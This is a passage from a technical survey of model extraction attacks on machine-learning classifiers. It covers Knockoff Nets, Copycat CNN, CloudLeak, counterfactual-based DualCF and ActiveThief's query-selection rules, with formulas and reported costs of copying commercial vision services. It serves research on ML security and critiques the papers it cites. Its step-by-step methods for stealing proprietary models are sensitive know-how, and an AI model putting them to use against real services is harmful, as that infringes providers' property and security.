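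Real samples raised agreement far more per query than altered ones. When Juuti and colleagues increased the number of seeds from 5 to 50 per class, without using altered images, agreement rose by 23 points to 93% on MNIST and by 29 points to 47% on GTSRB. The GTSRB result took 2,150 real photographs. The large-step T-RND attack reached 47.6% with 430 photographs, but needed about 50 times as many queries. If agreement is the goal, an attacker would do better to collect more real photographs, where possible, than to alter existing ones.

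The altered queries helped more with crafting adversarial examples. With 50 seeds per class and no altered images, targeted transferability on traffic signs was 25% with hard labels and 35% with soft labels, compared with 84.8% for the large-step attack.

Soft labels raised agreement by at most three points in these seed-only tests, far less than the gains Pal and colleagues found with 10,000 natural photographs. But soft labels did improve transferability, and with 50 seeds per class on MNIST, the share of adversarial examples that caused any error rose from 48% to 65%.

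Those errors also depend on how the attacker builds the final adversarial examples. With the same Papernot substitutes on MNIST, one-step FGSM fooled the target 24.4% of the time and I-FGSM 57.4%. Juuti and colleagues also tried 20 pairs in which the target and substitute had different architectures, and the mismatch reduced non-targeted transferability in 19 of them. Agreement with the target usually didn't suffer when the substitute was more complex than the target, but it was poor when the substitute was simpler.

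### CloudLeak and pretrained substitutes

Later attackers reduced the number of queries by starting from networks that already recognized images. In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) retrained only the last layers of networks pretrained on large public datasets, using the target's answers. They also proposed FeatureFool, a perturbation that works on the substitute's internal features, the numbers a hidden layer computes from an image.

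The attacker chooses a source image and a guide image from another class, then looks for a small change to the source that brings its features closer to the guide's. For an altered image *x′*, a source *x*<sub>s</sub>, a guide *x*<sub>t</sub> and features φ, the attacker minimises

$$d(x',x_s)+\lambda\max\big(D(\varphi(x'),\varphi(x_t))-D(\varphi(x'),\varphi(x_s))+M,\;0\big)$$

Here *d* measures the visible change, *D* measures distance between features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term reaches zero once the image's features are closer to the guide's than to the source's by the margin *M*. Yu and colleagues use the margin to control how confidently the substitute misclassifies the image, because they want queries near the boundary.

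They tested this on commercial services. The table compares it with unaltered images and with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, an established method that searches for a small change that causes misclassification.

| Service and task | Queries | Unaltered | CW | FeatureFool | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 1,290 | 45.30% | 61.25% | 66.91% | 77.93% |
| | 2,150 | 70.03% | 74.94% | 76.05% | 77.93% |
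| Microsoft, flowers | 1,530 | 64.02% | 69.22% | 72.35% | 90.69% |
| | 2,550 | 79.22% | 89.20% | 88.14% | 90.69% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | 1,000 | 72.30% | 85.10% | 87.10% | 92.10% |
| | 1,500 | 76.10% | 89.70% | 91.60% | 92.10% |
| Face++, facial emotions | 1,360 | 43.14% | 67.23% | 65.33% | 72.10% |
| | 2,000 | 58.10% | 71.19% | 70.76% | 72.10% |

All figures are test accuracy. Altered images were clearly better than unaltered ones at these budgets, but FeatureFool was at most slightly better than CW and sometimes worse. Yu and colleagues write that adversarial queries help less as the number of queries grows. The traffic-sign results fit this claim, since FeatureFool's lead over unaltered images fell from 21.6 points at the smaller budget to 6.0 at the larger one. For flowers and offensive images, the lead grew slightly.

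*CloudLeak* also used more real data than Juuti and colleagues did. Its published algorithm alters a fresh set of problem-domain images in each round, instead of repeatedly altering a few hundred seeds. The high accuracy after about 2,000 queries therefore doesn't show that FeatureFool could achieve the same result from a very small collection of images.

More recent results suggest that pretraining can improve a substitute considerably without altered images. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using 1,000 of its own training images and hard labels. A small substitute trained from scratch agreed with the target on 50.39% of test images, and a larger, pretrained one on 81.31%. The pretrained substitute reached 68.76% when the 1,000 images came from CINIC-10, a different dataset with the same ten classes. New perturbation methods should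 be compared with pretrained baselines like these, since a weak substitute trained from scratch is much easier to improve.

### Counterfactual explanations as queries

Some services perturb the sample for the attacker by returning a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's decision, such as how much more a rejected loan applicant would have to earn. This gives the attacker a labelled point just across the target's boundary without using the substitute's gradients. Such queries therefore resemble AdvPD queries but fall outside the narrow definition.

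Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues proposed the first such attack in 2020, training a substitute on the original inputs and their counterfactuals. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks on explanation tools, the attack reached about 93% agreement on a census-income dataset with 1,000 queries, even when the attacker knew only the individual distribution of each feature.

Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, found that training a substitute on queries and their counterfactuals can put the decision boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a bank approves loans for incomes above 50. It rejects an applicant with an income of 20 and returns a counterfactual of 51. A substitute trained on these two points tends to put the boundary midway between them, at 35.5. In DualCF, the attacker then submits 51 as a query and receives its counterfactual, 49. The midpoint of 49 and 51 is 50, the correct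 boundary.

For a two-class linear model, one such pair is enough to recover the boundary, however many features there are, because the midpoint lies on the boundary and the line between the two points is perpendicular to it. This works only if the service returns the nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance and places counterfactuals equally far from the boundary on both sides.

Wang and colleagues also tested DualCF on small neural networks, using two artificial datasets and three real ones about credit and house prices, all with two classes. Averaged over 100 runs, DualCF had the highest agreement when there were few queries, but the other methods caught up as the number grew. The algorithm requests two explanations per starting sample, but the comparison appears to count only the samples, which would favour DualCF. Wang and colleagues suggest that providers explain only unfavourable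 decisions, which could block the second request.

Later work has moved towards guarantees of how closely the substitute matches the target. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes a 2024 attack by Dissanayake and Dutta that guarantees a level of agreement between the two models, which depends on how quickly their outputs can change. *SoK* also covers an attack that recovers decision trees and random forests exactly, often with far fewer queries than the path-finding method of Tramèr and colleagues. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that the number of queries needed for a complete extraction is still unknown for many other types of model.

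## Natural data from outside the problem domain

An attacker who has no real samples to perturb can send the target photographs of unrelated subjects. Given a photograph of a tomato, a traffic-sign classifier must still divide its probability among its 43 signs, and might return 0.6 for "no entry" and 0.3 for "stop". These probabilities don't meaningfully describe the tomato, but the attacker learns from them that the target associates something red and round with those two signs. In 2018, two groups showed that an attacker can train an accurate copy on enough outputs of this kind.

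### Copycat CNN

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) got the idea for *Copycat CNN* from adversarial examples, which they saw as evidence that classifiers also operate on data unlike the kind they were built for. They guessed that a copy could therefore be trained without data from the problem domain.

They sent each target about 3.4 million photographs, mostly from ImageNet and the rest from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes. They recorded only the predicted class for each photograph and trained the copy on these labels, without setting a query budget or selecting which photographs to send. Targets and copies used VGG-16, a standard image network, and started from pretrained weights. The tasks were to recognise seven facial expressions, to recognise nine kinds of object (CIFAR-10 without frogs), and to tell whether a satellite image shows a pedestrian crossing.

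For comparison, they trained other networks on a smaller set of problem-domain images, with either the original labels or the target model's. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes.

| Training data | Expressions | Objects | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own training data | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Unrelated photographs, target's labels | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Problem-domain images, original labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
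| Problem-domain images, target's labels | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Both sets of images, target's labels | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

Copies trained only on unrelated photographs reached between 93.7% and 99.2% of their targets' accuracy. But the photographs were closer to some of the three tasks than to others. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, which probably helped the copy of the object classifier. The copy of the facial expression classifier had already been pretrained to recognise faces before the first query. The crossings task is the furthest from the photographs, but it has only two classes.

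Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied Microsoft's commercial emotion-recognition service, which took four days of querying and cost $342.07. The copy reached 97.3% of the service's accuracy, but the service itself scored only 35.1% on their test images, and similar accuracy does not guarantee that the two models give the same answers. Problem-domain data was also far cheaper here. A copy trained on 65,660 pictures of faces, which cost $6.57 to label, scored 35.4%, slightly above the service.

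### Knockoff Nets

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) attacked classifiers with more classes, using 60,000 queries and soft labels. The targets recognised 256 kinds of everyday object (Caltech256), 200 species of bird (CUBS200), 67 types of indoor scene (Indoor67) and five grades of diabetic eye disease in retinal scans (Diabetic5). The attacker didn't know what the output classes meant. In the main experiments, target and copy were both ResNet-34 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

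The queries came from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs or about 550,000 photographs in OpenImages, a collection gathered from Flickr. "Random" means the attacker drew images blindly, and the "adaptive" strategy is explained below. All figures are test accuracy.

| Target | Accuracy of target | ImageNet, random | OpenImages, random | ImageNet, adaptive | OpenImages, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
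| Caltech256 | 78.8% | 75.4% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 74.2% |
| CUBS200 | 76.5% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| Indoor67 | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| Diabetic5 | 58.1% | 47.7% | 47.0% | 44.6% | 47.7% |

Copies trained on random photographs reached 81% to 96% of the targets' accuracy. For birds, a copy trained on the target's own training images reached 70.3% accuracy, and one trained on random ImageNet photographs did nearly as well. But the attacker needed ten times as many ImageNet photographs, because the bird dataset has only about 6,000 training images.

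In a well-known experiment from "Knockoff Nets", Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial face-analysis service for $30. They queried it with two collections of face images rather than unrelated images, because the service returns nothing for a picture without a face. The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy.

### Learning which categories to sample

Random sampling wastes queries if, for example, the attacker keeps sending dogs to a bird classifier. ImageNet's photographs come with category labels, and the adaptive strategy uses them to learn which categories are worth querying. It treats each category as a slot machine with an unknown payout:

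1. Every category *z* has a score *H*(*z*), and the attacker draws a category at random, favouring those with high scores.
2. The attacker sends a few images from that category to the target.
3. The attacker computes a reward *r* from the answers and compares it with the recent average reward *r̄*.
4. If the reward is above average, the score of the drawn category rises and all others fall. If it is below average, the reverse happens.

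The probability of drawing a category is

$$\pi(z)=\frac{e^{H(z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{H(z')}}$$

and after drawing *z*, the attacker updates its score and the score of every other category *z′* by

$$H(z)\leftarrow H(z)+\alpha(r-\bar r)\big(1-\pi(z)\big),\qquad H(z')\leftarrow H(z')-\alpha(r-\bar r)\,\pi(z').$$

The learning rate α is one divided by the number of times the attacker has drawn *z*. Suppose there are three categories, birds, dogs and cars, with equal scores. The attacker draws birds for the first time and gets a reward of 0.9 when the average is 0.5. The score for birds rises by 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27 and the other two each fall by 0.13, so the chance of drawing birds next time rises from 33% to 43%.

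The second update in the paper has a plus sign, presumably by mistake. With two categories, a plus sign would change both scores by the same amount, so the attacker would never learn a preference.

Learning a separate score for each of ImageNet's thousand categories is slow, so Orekondy and colleagues grouped them into 30 clusters of similar-looking categories. The attacker draws a cluster, then a category within it, and learns scores for both.

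The reward combines up to three quantities. Certainty is the gap between the target's two highest probabilities, and a large gap suggests that the image resembles those the target was trained on. Diversity is high when the target's answer favours classes it has recently predicted less often, which stops the attacker from exploiting a single class. Loss is high when the copy's prediction differs from the target's.

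The adaptive strategy worked very well when the pool included the target's own training images among 2.2 million others. On birds, it needed 10,000 queries to match what random sampling achieved with 60,000. With unrelated pools, it gained between 0.3 and 4.5 percentage points on the first three targets in the table. Orekondy and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all targets, but on retinal scans the strategy lost 3.1 points with ImageNet and gained only 0.7 with OpenImages. They explain that this target gave confident answers to every image, so the certainty reward carried little information.

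### Universal thief datasets

The adaptive strategy was tested only on pools that people had already sorted into categories. Pal and colleagues designed ActiveThief to work without such annotations. An early version of that work, *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), introduced the term "universal thief dataset" for a large and varied public collection that an attacker can use against many targets. The collection only has to contain the right type of media, such as images or text. Pal, Gupta and colleagues used a subset of ImageNet for every image classifier and sentences from Wikipedia for every text classifier.

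To see how much such a pool can offer, Pal and colleagues sent all of it to each target and recorded hard labels.

| Target | Pool | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 120,000 ImageNet images | 98.54% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 120,000 ImageNet images | 84.99% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 120,000 ImageNet images | 93.68% |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 89,000 Wikipedia samples | 86.21% |
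| IMDB (full film reviews) | 89,000 Wikipedia samples | 86.38% |
| AG News (news items) | 89,000 Wikipedia samples | 90.07% |

Agreement was higher than with noise on all six targets, though the gain was modest on film-review sentences. The 2019 version used 100,000 images and reported 81.57% for CIFAR-10 and 91.42% for traffic signs, so larger pools may still have been improving agreement.

"Universal" is too strong a term for a pool tested on only a handful of standard datasets. The pool's effectiveness also depends on its variety. Pal and colleagues found that agreement was consistently worse with CIFAR-10 as the pool, though they give no figures.

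### Why unrelated images work

One explanation is that natural images of all kinds share edges, textures and simple shapes. A copy that learns to respond to these features as the target does on pictures of furniture can apply what it learned to pictures of birds. None of these experiments isolates this effect. The copies in *Copycat CNN* and *Knockoff Nets* started from pretrained networks, so they already had such features. The ActiveThief image copies started from random weights and still did well, which shows that an attacker does not need pretraining.

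However, using natural data does not guarantee an accurate copy. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) queried four image classifiers with only retinal scans. The copies had between 3.9% and 41.9% accuracy, compared with 74.6% to 98.1% for the targets.

Photographs also produce a wider range of labels than noise. When Pal and colleagues sent noise to their targets, "six" dominated the digit classifier's labels and "frog" dominated the CIFAR-10 classifier's, which left few examples of the other classes. Photographs can also leave some classes with few examples. In the Copycat experiment, Microsoft's emotion service assigned the label "contempt" to fewer than 60 of the 3.4 million photographs, and the attackers dropped that class from the copy.

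The evidence that coverage matters is mostly correlational. Atli and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using ImageNet photographs, few of which the target labelled "deer" or "horse". The copy was 11 points less accurate than the target on deer and 17 points less accurate on horses, compared with 2 to 7 points on the other eight classes. Correia-Silva and colleagues tried to correct such imbalances by discarding images until the classes occurred as often as in the target's training data. This did not help, but losing more than 40% of the images could have cancelled out any benefit.

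The remaining explanation, as in the tomato example, is that every answer, however absurd, is evidence about how the target divides up the input space. The best support comes from classes that never appear in the pool. ImageNet has no category for Homer Simpson, but the Caltech256 target gave one ImageNet photograph a probability of 0.81 for that class. After training on such answers, the copy recognised real pictures of Homer Simpson. Orekondy and colleagues found that the copies did better on classes with a counterpart in the pool, but performance on the other classes was still above 70%.

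*Copycat CNN* makes a more controlled comparison, though with problem-domain images. It trains two networks on the same object photographs, one with the original labels and one with the target's. The target's labels raised accuracy from 82.1% to 90.0%, so they carried information that the images and their correct labels did not.

### How unrelated are the images?

ImageNet contains several of CIFAR-10's classes, so ImageNet queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier are only partly "non-problem-domain". If copies learn mainly from images in these shared classes, the attack is problem-domain extraction with many wasted queries.

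Orekondy and colleagues counted a target's class as covered if ImageNet has the same category or a subtype of it, such as "Maltese dog" for "dog". By this rule, ImageNet covers 42% of the classes in Caltech256, 15% of the indoor scenes, 1% of the bird species and none of the retinal grades. They call these figures lower bounds. The rule excludes broader categories, so ImageNet's hummingbird category does not count towards the three hummingbird species that the target tells apart.

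Atli and colleagues state that CIFAR-10's labels do not overlap with ImageNet's. This is true only if overlap means identical labels, since CIFAR-10 has "dog" and ImageNet has "Maltese dog". Later in the same paper, they acknowledge that the two datasets contain the same families of classes.

Their defence experiments offer a better measure of distance. They trained a filter to distinguish ImageNet photographs from each target's own kind of image, which should be easy only if the two differ. The table shows the filter's success alongside the results of their own Knockoff Nets attack, which used 100,000 random ImageNet photographs and soft labels.

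| Target | ImageNet photographs the filter caught | Own images the filter let through | Accuracy of target | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 63% | 56% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| CUBS200 | 93% | 93% | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 99% | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Diabetic5 | 99% | 99% | 71.1% | 53.5% |

The filter did little better than chance at separating Caltech256 from ImageNet, so ImageNet is hardly outside that problem domain. But closeness to the problem domain does not predict how well the attack works. The copies of the Caltech256 and traffic-sign classifiers both kept 97% of their target's accuracy, although the filter separated traffic signs from ImageNet almost perfectly. ImageNet also has no category for handwritten digits, yet it produced 98.54% agreement on MNIST. Overlap therefore can't be the main reason the attack works on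 these targets.

Overlap between the query images and the problem domain probably helps. ImageNet has no deer category and only one for ordinary horses, the sorrel, which would explain why the target model labelled so few ImageNet photographs as deer or horses in the CIFAR-10 attack. Even so, the copy correctly classified 84% of deer images.

Orekondy and colleagues came closest to testing the attack without matching categories. They started with the 2.2-million-image pool that included the target's training data and reduced the overlap in steps. Random sampling did equally well at every level of overlap. This is limited evidence, because Caltech256's training images made up only about 1% of that pool, so a random draw would have included few of them anyway. The adaptive strategy lost accuracy on some targets when matching categories were removed and the reward was based only on certainty.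 Its accuracy recovered when the reward also included diversity and loss.

Neither group removed all overlapping classes from the attacker's queries, so neither measured how much accuracy an attack on a target like CIFAR-10 would lose without ImageNet's animals and vehicles. Atli and colleagues removed overlapping classes only when training some of their filters.

The evidence on variety is more direct, though also imperfect. The poor results with retinal scans could mean that the scans were too alike or that they were too far from the targets' tasks. The reverse attack favours the first explanation, because ImageNet photographs produced a retinal classifier with 53.5% accuracy despite being just as far from its task. However, this classifier has only five classes, which makes a moderate score easier to reach.

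Readers can't tell from an attack's name what data it used. *Knockoff Nets* has become a standard baseline, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes running it with queries held out from the target's own dataset. Results from that set-up don't show how well the attack works with unrelated images.

### Hard labels and targets without pretraining

Atli and colleagues also tested whether the attack depends on soft labels. With hard labels, the copy's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0% on birds, from 68.5% to 41.9% on Caltech256 and from 71.1% to 53.6% on CIFAR-10. It fell by less than five points on retinal scans and by less than one on traffic signs. The soft-label scores are mostly lower than in their main experiment, and they do not explain why.

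They attribute the losses to the number of classes, since a single label gives less information when there are 200 possibilities. This explanation fits the bird results but not the rest. The loss was 17.5 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but almost zero on the traffic-sign target, which has 43.

If a service returns slightly more than one label, the attacker regains much of the accuracy lost with hard labels. In experiments by Orekondy and colleagues on Caltech256, copied models trained on hard labels reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy of those trained on full probabilities. This rose to 91% with the two highest probabilities and 96% with the top five. Rounding all probabilities to two decimals reduced accuracy by only about 1%.

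Atli and colleagues also attacked two smaller targets trained from scratch. Their copy of a traffic-sign classifier reached 54.5% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for the target, and their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 61.4%, compared with 84.5%. They concluded that the attack is less effective when the target is not based on a pretrained model.

The ActiveThief results count against this as a general rule. Pal and colleagues attacked custom-built networks with hard labels and reached 93.68% agreement on traffic signs. Their copy had the same architecture as the target, which an attacker might not know, but a mismatch did limited damage, as agreement never fell below 80.95% when they varied the number of convolution blocks in target and copy between two and four. Atli and colleagues' copies were large pretrained networks imitating much smaller ones, and that difference in design may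 have mattered more than the target's lack of pretraining.

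## How ActiveThief selects its queries

ActiveThief works best when the attacker sends the whole pool to the target, but an attacker limited to 10,000 or 20,000 queries has to decide which images to send. ActiveThief selects them using methods from active learning, the study of how to train a good model from few labels by choosing which samples to label.

Researchers developed active learning for tasks where people label the data and their time is expensive. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, wanted to find newswire headlines on rare topics. If one headline in a thousand is on the topic, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none. They trained a classifier on three examples, picked the four headlines whose classifications were least certain, looked up their labels and retrained, repeating this 249 times. In the best case, random sampling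 needed 500 times as many labels to train an equally good classifier.

ActiveThief selects its queries from a pool. Active learning also includes query synthesis and a stream-based approach, in which samples arrive one at a time and the learner must immediately keep or discard each one. Lewis and Gale avoided synthesis because people probably couldn't make sense of artificial text. This objection doesn't apply to extraction, because a target model returns a label for any input.

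Extraction also differs from ordinary active learning because the pool can contain a different kind of data from the test set. Lewis and Gale trained and tested on the same kind of headline. An ActiveThief attacker chooses among ImageNet photographs but wants a copy that agrees with the target on, for example, traffic signs. A rule that finds the best photographs for imitating the target on ImageNet may not find the best ones for imitating it on signs.

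### The five steps

The loop works like this:

1. The attacker draws the seed samples at random from the pool.
2. The attacker sends them to the target and stores the labels.
3. The attacker trains a substitute from scratch on all the labelled samples gathered so far.
4. The attacker runs the substitute on every remaining image in the pool and records its probabilities.
5. The attacker applies a selection rule to choose the next *k* images, then returns to step 2.

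After the last batch of labels, the attacker trains the substitute once more and keeps it as the copy.

Pal and colleagues spent 10% of the query budget on seeds and 20% on a validation set, which the attacker uses to decide when to stop training. They divided the rest equally among the rounds. With a budget of *B* queries and *N* rounds, the batch size is

$$k=\frac{(1-0.2)B-0.1B}{N}=\frac{0.7B}{N}.$$

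With 20,000 queries and ten rounds, the attacker uses 4,000 validation images, 2,000 seeds and ten batches of 1,400. The selection rule therefore determines 14,000 of the queries, and the other 6,000 are random whichever rule the attacker uses.

Each training run on images lasts up to 1,000 passes over the data and stops early after 100 passes without improvement. The attacker keeps the version with the best F-score on the validation set. The validation images also come from ImageNet, so the version that best imitates the target on them may not be the best on traffic signs, and an attacker with no problem-domain data can't check whether it is.

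Every training run starts from the same random weights, so apart from chance variation in training, the final substitute depends on which images the attacker collected and not on their order. This also simplifies the comparison with random selection. Random choices don't depend on the substitute, so Pal and colleagues drew all the random queries at once and trained the substitute only once.

Step 4 uses no queries because the attacker makes all the predictions with the substitute. With a budget of 20,000 queries, that is about 917,000 predictions over the ten rounds. Ranking the pool by the target's answers would be pointless, since the attacker would have to query the target on every image before choosing any.

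The substitute also returns a full set of probabilities even if the target returns only hard labels, so the attacker can use all of the rules below against a hard-label target.

The published formula for step 4 has a small error. It removes the images queried in later rounds from the pool but not the seeds, so an attacker who followed it literally might query the same image twice. The pseudocode in the 2019 version removes every training image that already has a label.

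### Random and uncertainty selection

The simplest rule is to pick *k* images from the pool uniformly at random. It serves as the baseline for the others.

The uncertainty rule picks the images for which the substitute's probabilities have the highest entropy. For an image with predicted probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose a target has three classes, the attacker can make two more queries, and three images remain in the pool:

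| Image | Substitute's probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.10 |
| *b* | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.74 |
| *d* | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 0.39 |

The attacker queries *a* and *b*. The substitute assigns nearly equal probabilities to three classes for *a* and to two for *b*, so the target's label will resolve uncertainty in both cases.

Lewis and Gale picked the headlines with probabilities closest to 0.5. They had only two classes, so entropy would have given the same ranking. They also took half of each batch from just above 0.5 and half from just below it, so normally no more than half of a batch could be exact duplicates. ActiveThief's uncertainty rule doesn't limit duplicates in this way.

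The appendix to the VarDetect paper misprints the entropy formula as Σ log *p*<sub>j</sub>, without the minus sign or the factor *p*<sub>j</sub>. The misprinted formula gives the same ranking in this example, with scores of −3.30 for *a*, −6.01 for *b* and −6.10 for *d*, but *b* and *d* are nearly tied. If the probabilities for *b* were (0.50, 0.499, 0.001), its score would fall to −8.30 and the attacker would query *d* instead, even though the substitute's prediction for *d* is much more confident. This happens because the misprinted sum depends mostly on the least likely classes, which have little weight in true entropy. The experiments were probably unaffected, because Pal and colleagues based their code on the public ActiveThief implementation.

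The same image can score highly on both the uncertainty rule and the certainty reward in *Knockoff Nets*, because the rule depends on the substitute's confidence and the reward on the target's.

The main weakness of uncertainty selection is redundancy. The attacker scores each image separately, so if the substitute's prediction is uncertain for one photograph of a lighthouse, it will probably be uncertain for twenty similar ones. All of them may end up in the same batch of 1,400, though labels for the first few would have been enough.

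In classical active learning, this matters less because the learner retrains after each label before choosing the next query. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that this is impractical for deep networks because each label would require a full training run and one more label rarely changes the network noticeably. In their image-classification experiments, they tried an idealised version of uncertainty sampling that used the true labels of the whole pool to favour the images on which the network had the highest loss. Even this version did worse than random selection. They attribute the result to similarity between images in the same batch, and a plot of the chosen images shows large parts of the pool left uncovered.

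### k-Center selection

Sener and Savarese proposed choosing images that cover the pool as evenly as possible. In their method, the labelled images act as centres, and the aim is to add *k* new centres so that no image in the pool is far from its nearest centre. For a set *L* of images that already have labels, a set *S* of new ones and a distance Δ, the problem is

$$\min_{|S|\le k}\;\max_i\;\min_{j\in S\cup L}\Delta(x_i,x_j).$$

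The k-Center problem is to choose a fixed number of images as centres so that the largest distance from any image to its nearest centre is as small as possible. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for all large instances. ActiveThief uses the simple greedy procedure that Sener and Savarese start from. The attacker finds the image farthest from its nearest centre, makes it a centre, updates the distances and repeats until the batch is full. The largest distance is then at most twice the smallest possible.

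ActiveThief measures the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between the substitute's predicted probabilities for them. Suppose the attacker has already queried one image, *c*, for which the substitute now predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The table shows the distance from each candidate to its nearest centre.

| Image | Before the first pick | After picking *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.69 | 0.69 |
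| *b* | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *d* | 1.20 | Already picked |

The attacker using k-Center picks *d* and then *a*, while the uncertainty rule would have picked *a* and *b*. This leaves *b* at a distance of 0.39 from its nearest centre, *a*, whereas picking *a* and *b* would have left *d* at a distance of 0.70. The k-Center picks cover the three candidates better, although the substitute's prediction for *d* already had fairly high confidence.

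The attacker can choose the whole batch before sending any of it, because the distances depend only on the substitute's predictions. In both versions of the ActiveThief paper, each image gets the target's label when it becomes a centre, but the next pick doesn't depend on that label.

Sener and Savarese measured distance using the activations of the network's final fully connected layer, whereas ActiveThief uses output probabilities, which contain less information. For example, two very different photographs that both receive a probability of 0.99 for "stop sign" are very close together in ActiveThief's version, so the attacker is unlikely to query both, though their activations might be further apart. However, two sets of probabilities can never be more than √2 apart, so no single odd image can be extremely far from the rest.

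Using probabilities also makes k-Center more similar to uncertainty selection than its description suggests. *Model Extraction and Active Learning*, a master's thesis by ActiveThief co-author Shukla (2020), reports that the training loss was close to zero at the end of each round. With hard labels, this means the substitute gives nearly all the probability to one class for each image it has trained on. The centres therefore lie near the corners of the probability space, such as (1, 0, 0). Once every corner has a centre nearby, the point farthest from all the centres is the one where all classes are equally likely, which is also the point of maximum entropy.

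The first pick in such a round should therefore be an image that the uncertainty rule would also rank highly. Later picks differ because k-Center avoids images similar to those already in the batch. If a class has no centre yet, k-Center instead favours an image that the substitute confidently assigns to that class, as happened with *d*.

Sener and Savarese also proved that if every image in the pool lies within a distance δ of a labelled one, the network's average loss over the pool is at most a constant times δ, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. The proof assumes that the network fits the labelled images perfectly and that class probabilities change gradually from one image to a similar one. Under these assumptions, a new label lowers the bound only if it reduces δ.

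The guarantee covers new data only if the pool comes from the same distribution, and ActiveThief's pool does not. Covering ImageNet well guarantees at most that the copy imitates the target well on ImageNet. The proof also does not apply to ActiveThief's changed distance measure, because images with the same predicted probabilities can have different labels.

The main weakness of k-Center in practice is that it can select images that are far from the others simply because they are unusual. The labels of these outliers may provide little information about the rest of the pool. The label for *d* also adds little if the substitute's confident prediction is right. Sener and Savarese reduced the problem with outliers by allowing the algorithm to leave up to one image in 10,000 uncovered. This version improved accuracy slightly but took several minutes to choose 5,000 images, compared with two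 seconds for the greedy step alone. ActiveThief uses only the greedy step.

### DeepFool and DFAL

DFAL (DeepFool Active Learning) selects the images for which DeepFool needs the smallest change to alter the substitute's prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) developed DeepFool to measure how easily small changes can fool a classifier.

For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the smallest change exactly. Suppose the classifier predicts "yes" when *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + β is positive. The shortest path to the boundary runs at a right angle to it, so the smallest change *r* and its length are

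$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w,\qquad \|r\|=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|}.$$

Take *w* = (3, 4) and β = 0, so that *w* has length 5. Two candidates give:

| Candidate | *f*(*x*) | Distance to boundary | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 5 | 1 | (0.4, −0.3) |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 1 | 0.2 | (0.08, −0.06) |

With one query left, a DFAL attacker chooses (0.2, 0.1).

The boundary of a neural network is curved, so DeepFool approaches it in steps. At each step, it replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current point and moves to where that approximation equals zero. It stops when the prediction changes. For example, suppose a model with one input, *x*, predicts "yes" when *x*² − 2 is positive. For positive inputs, the boundary is at about 1.414. Starting from 2, the first step leads to 1.5 and the second to about 1.417. Further steps would get closer but never cross the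 boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore lengthen the total change by 2%, which here moves the input to about 1.405, just across the boundary.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class at each step and moves towards the closest one, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a wrong class in advance. The resulting change can be larger than necessary, but any change that alters the prediction gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool's changes were about a fifth as large as those from the fast gradient sign method, so it gives a better estimate of the distance.

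Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, turned this measure into a selection rule. In ActiveThief's version, the attacker runs DeepFool on every image *x* left in the pool, gets an altered image *x̂* that the substitute classifies differently, and computes

$$\alpha=\|x-\hat x\|^2.$$

The attacker then queries the *k* images with the smallest values of α.

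The attacker sends only the original images to the target, so DFAL queries count as non-problem-domain rather than adversarial problem-domain (AdvPD) queries. In the linear example, the attacker sends (0.2, 0.1) and discards the altered point.

Ducoffe and Precioso did add the altered images to the training set, giving each one the same label as its original. This doubled the data without any extra labelling. They argue that this can't introduce wrong labels, because an adversarial change is too small to alter what a person sees in the image, such as which digit it shows.

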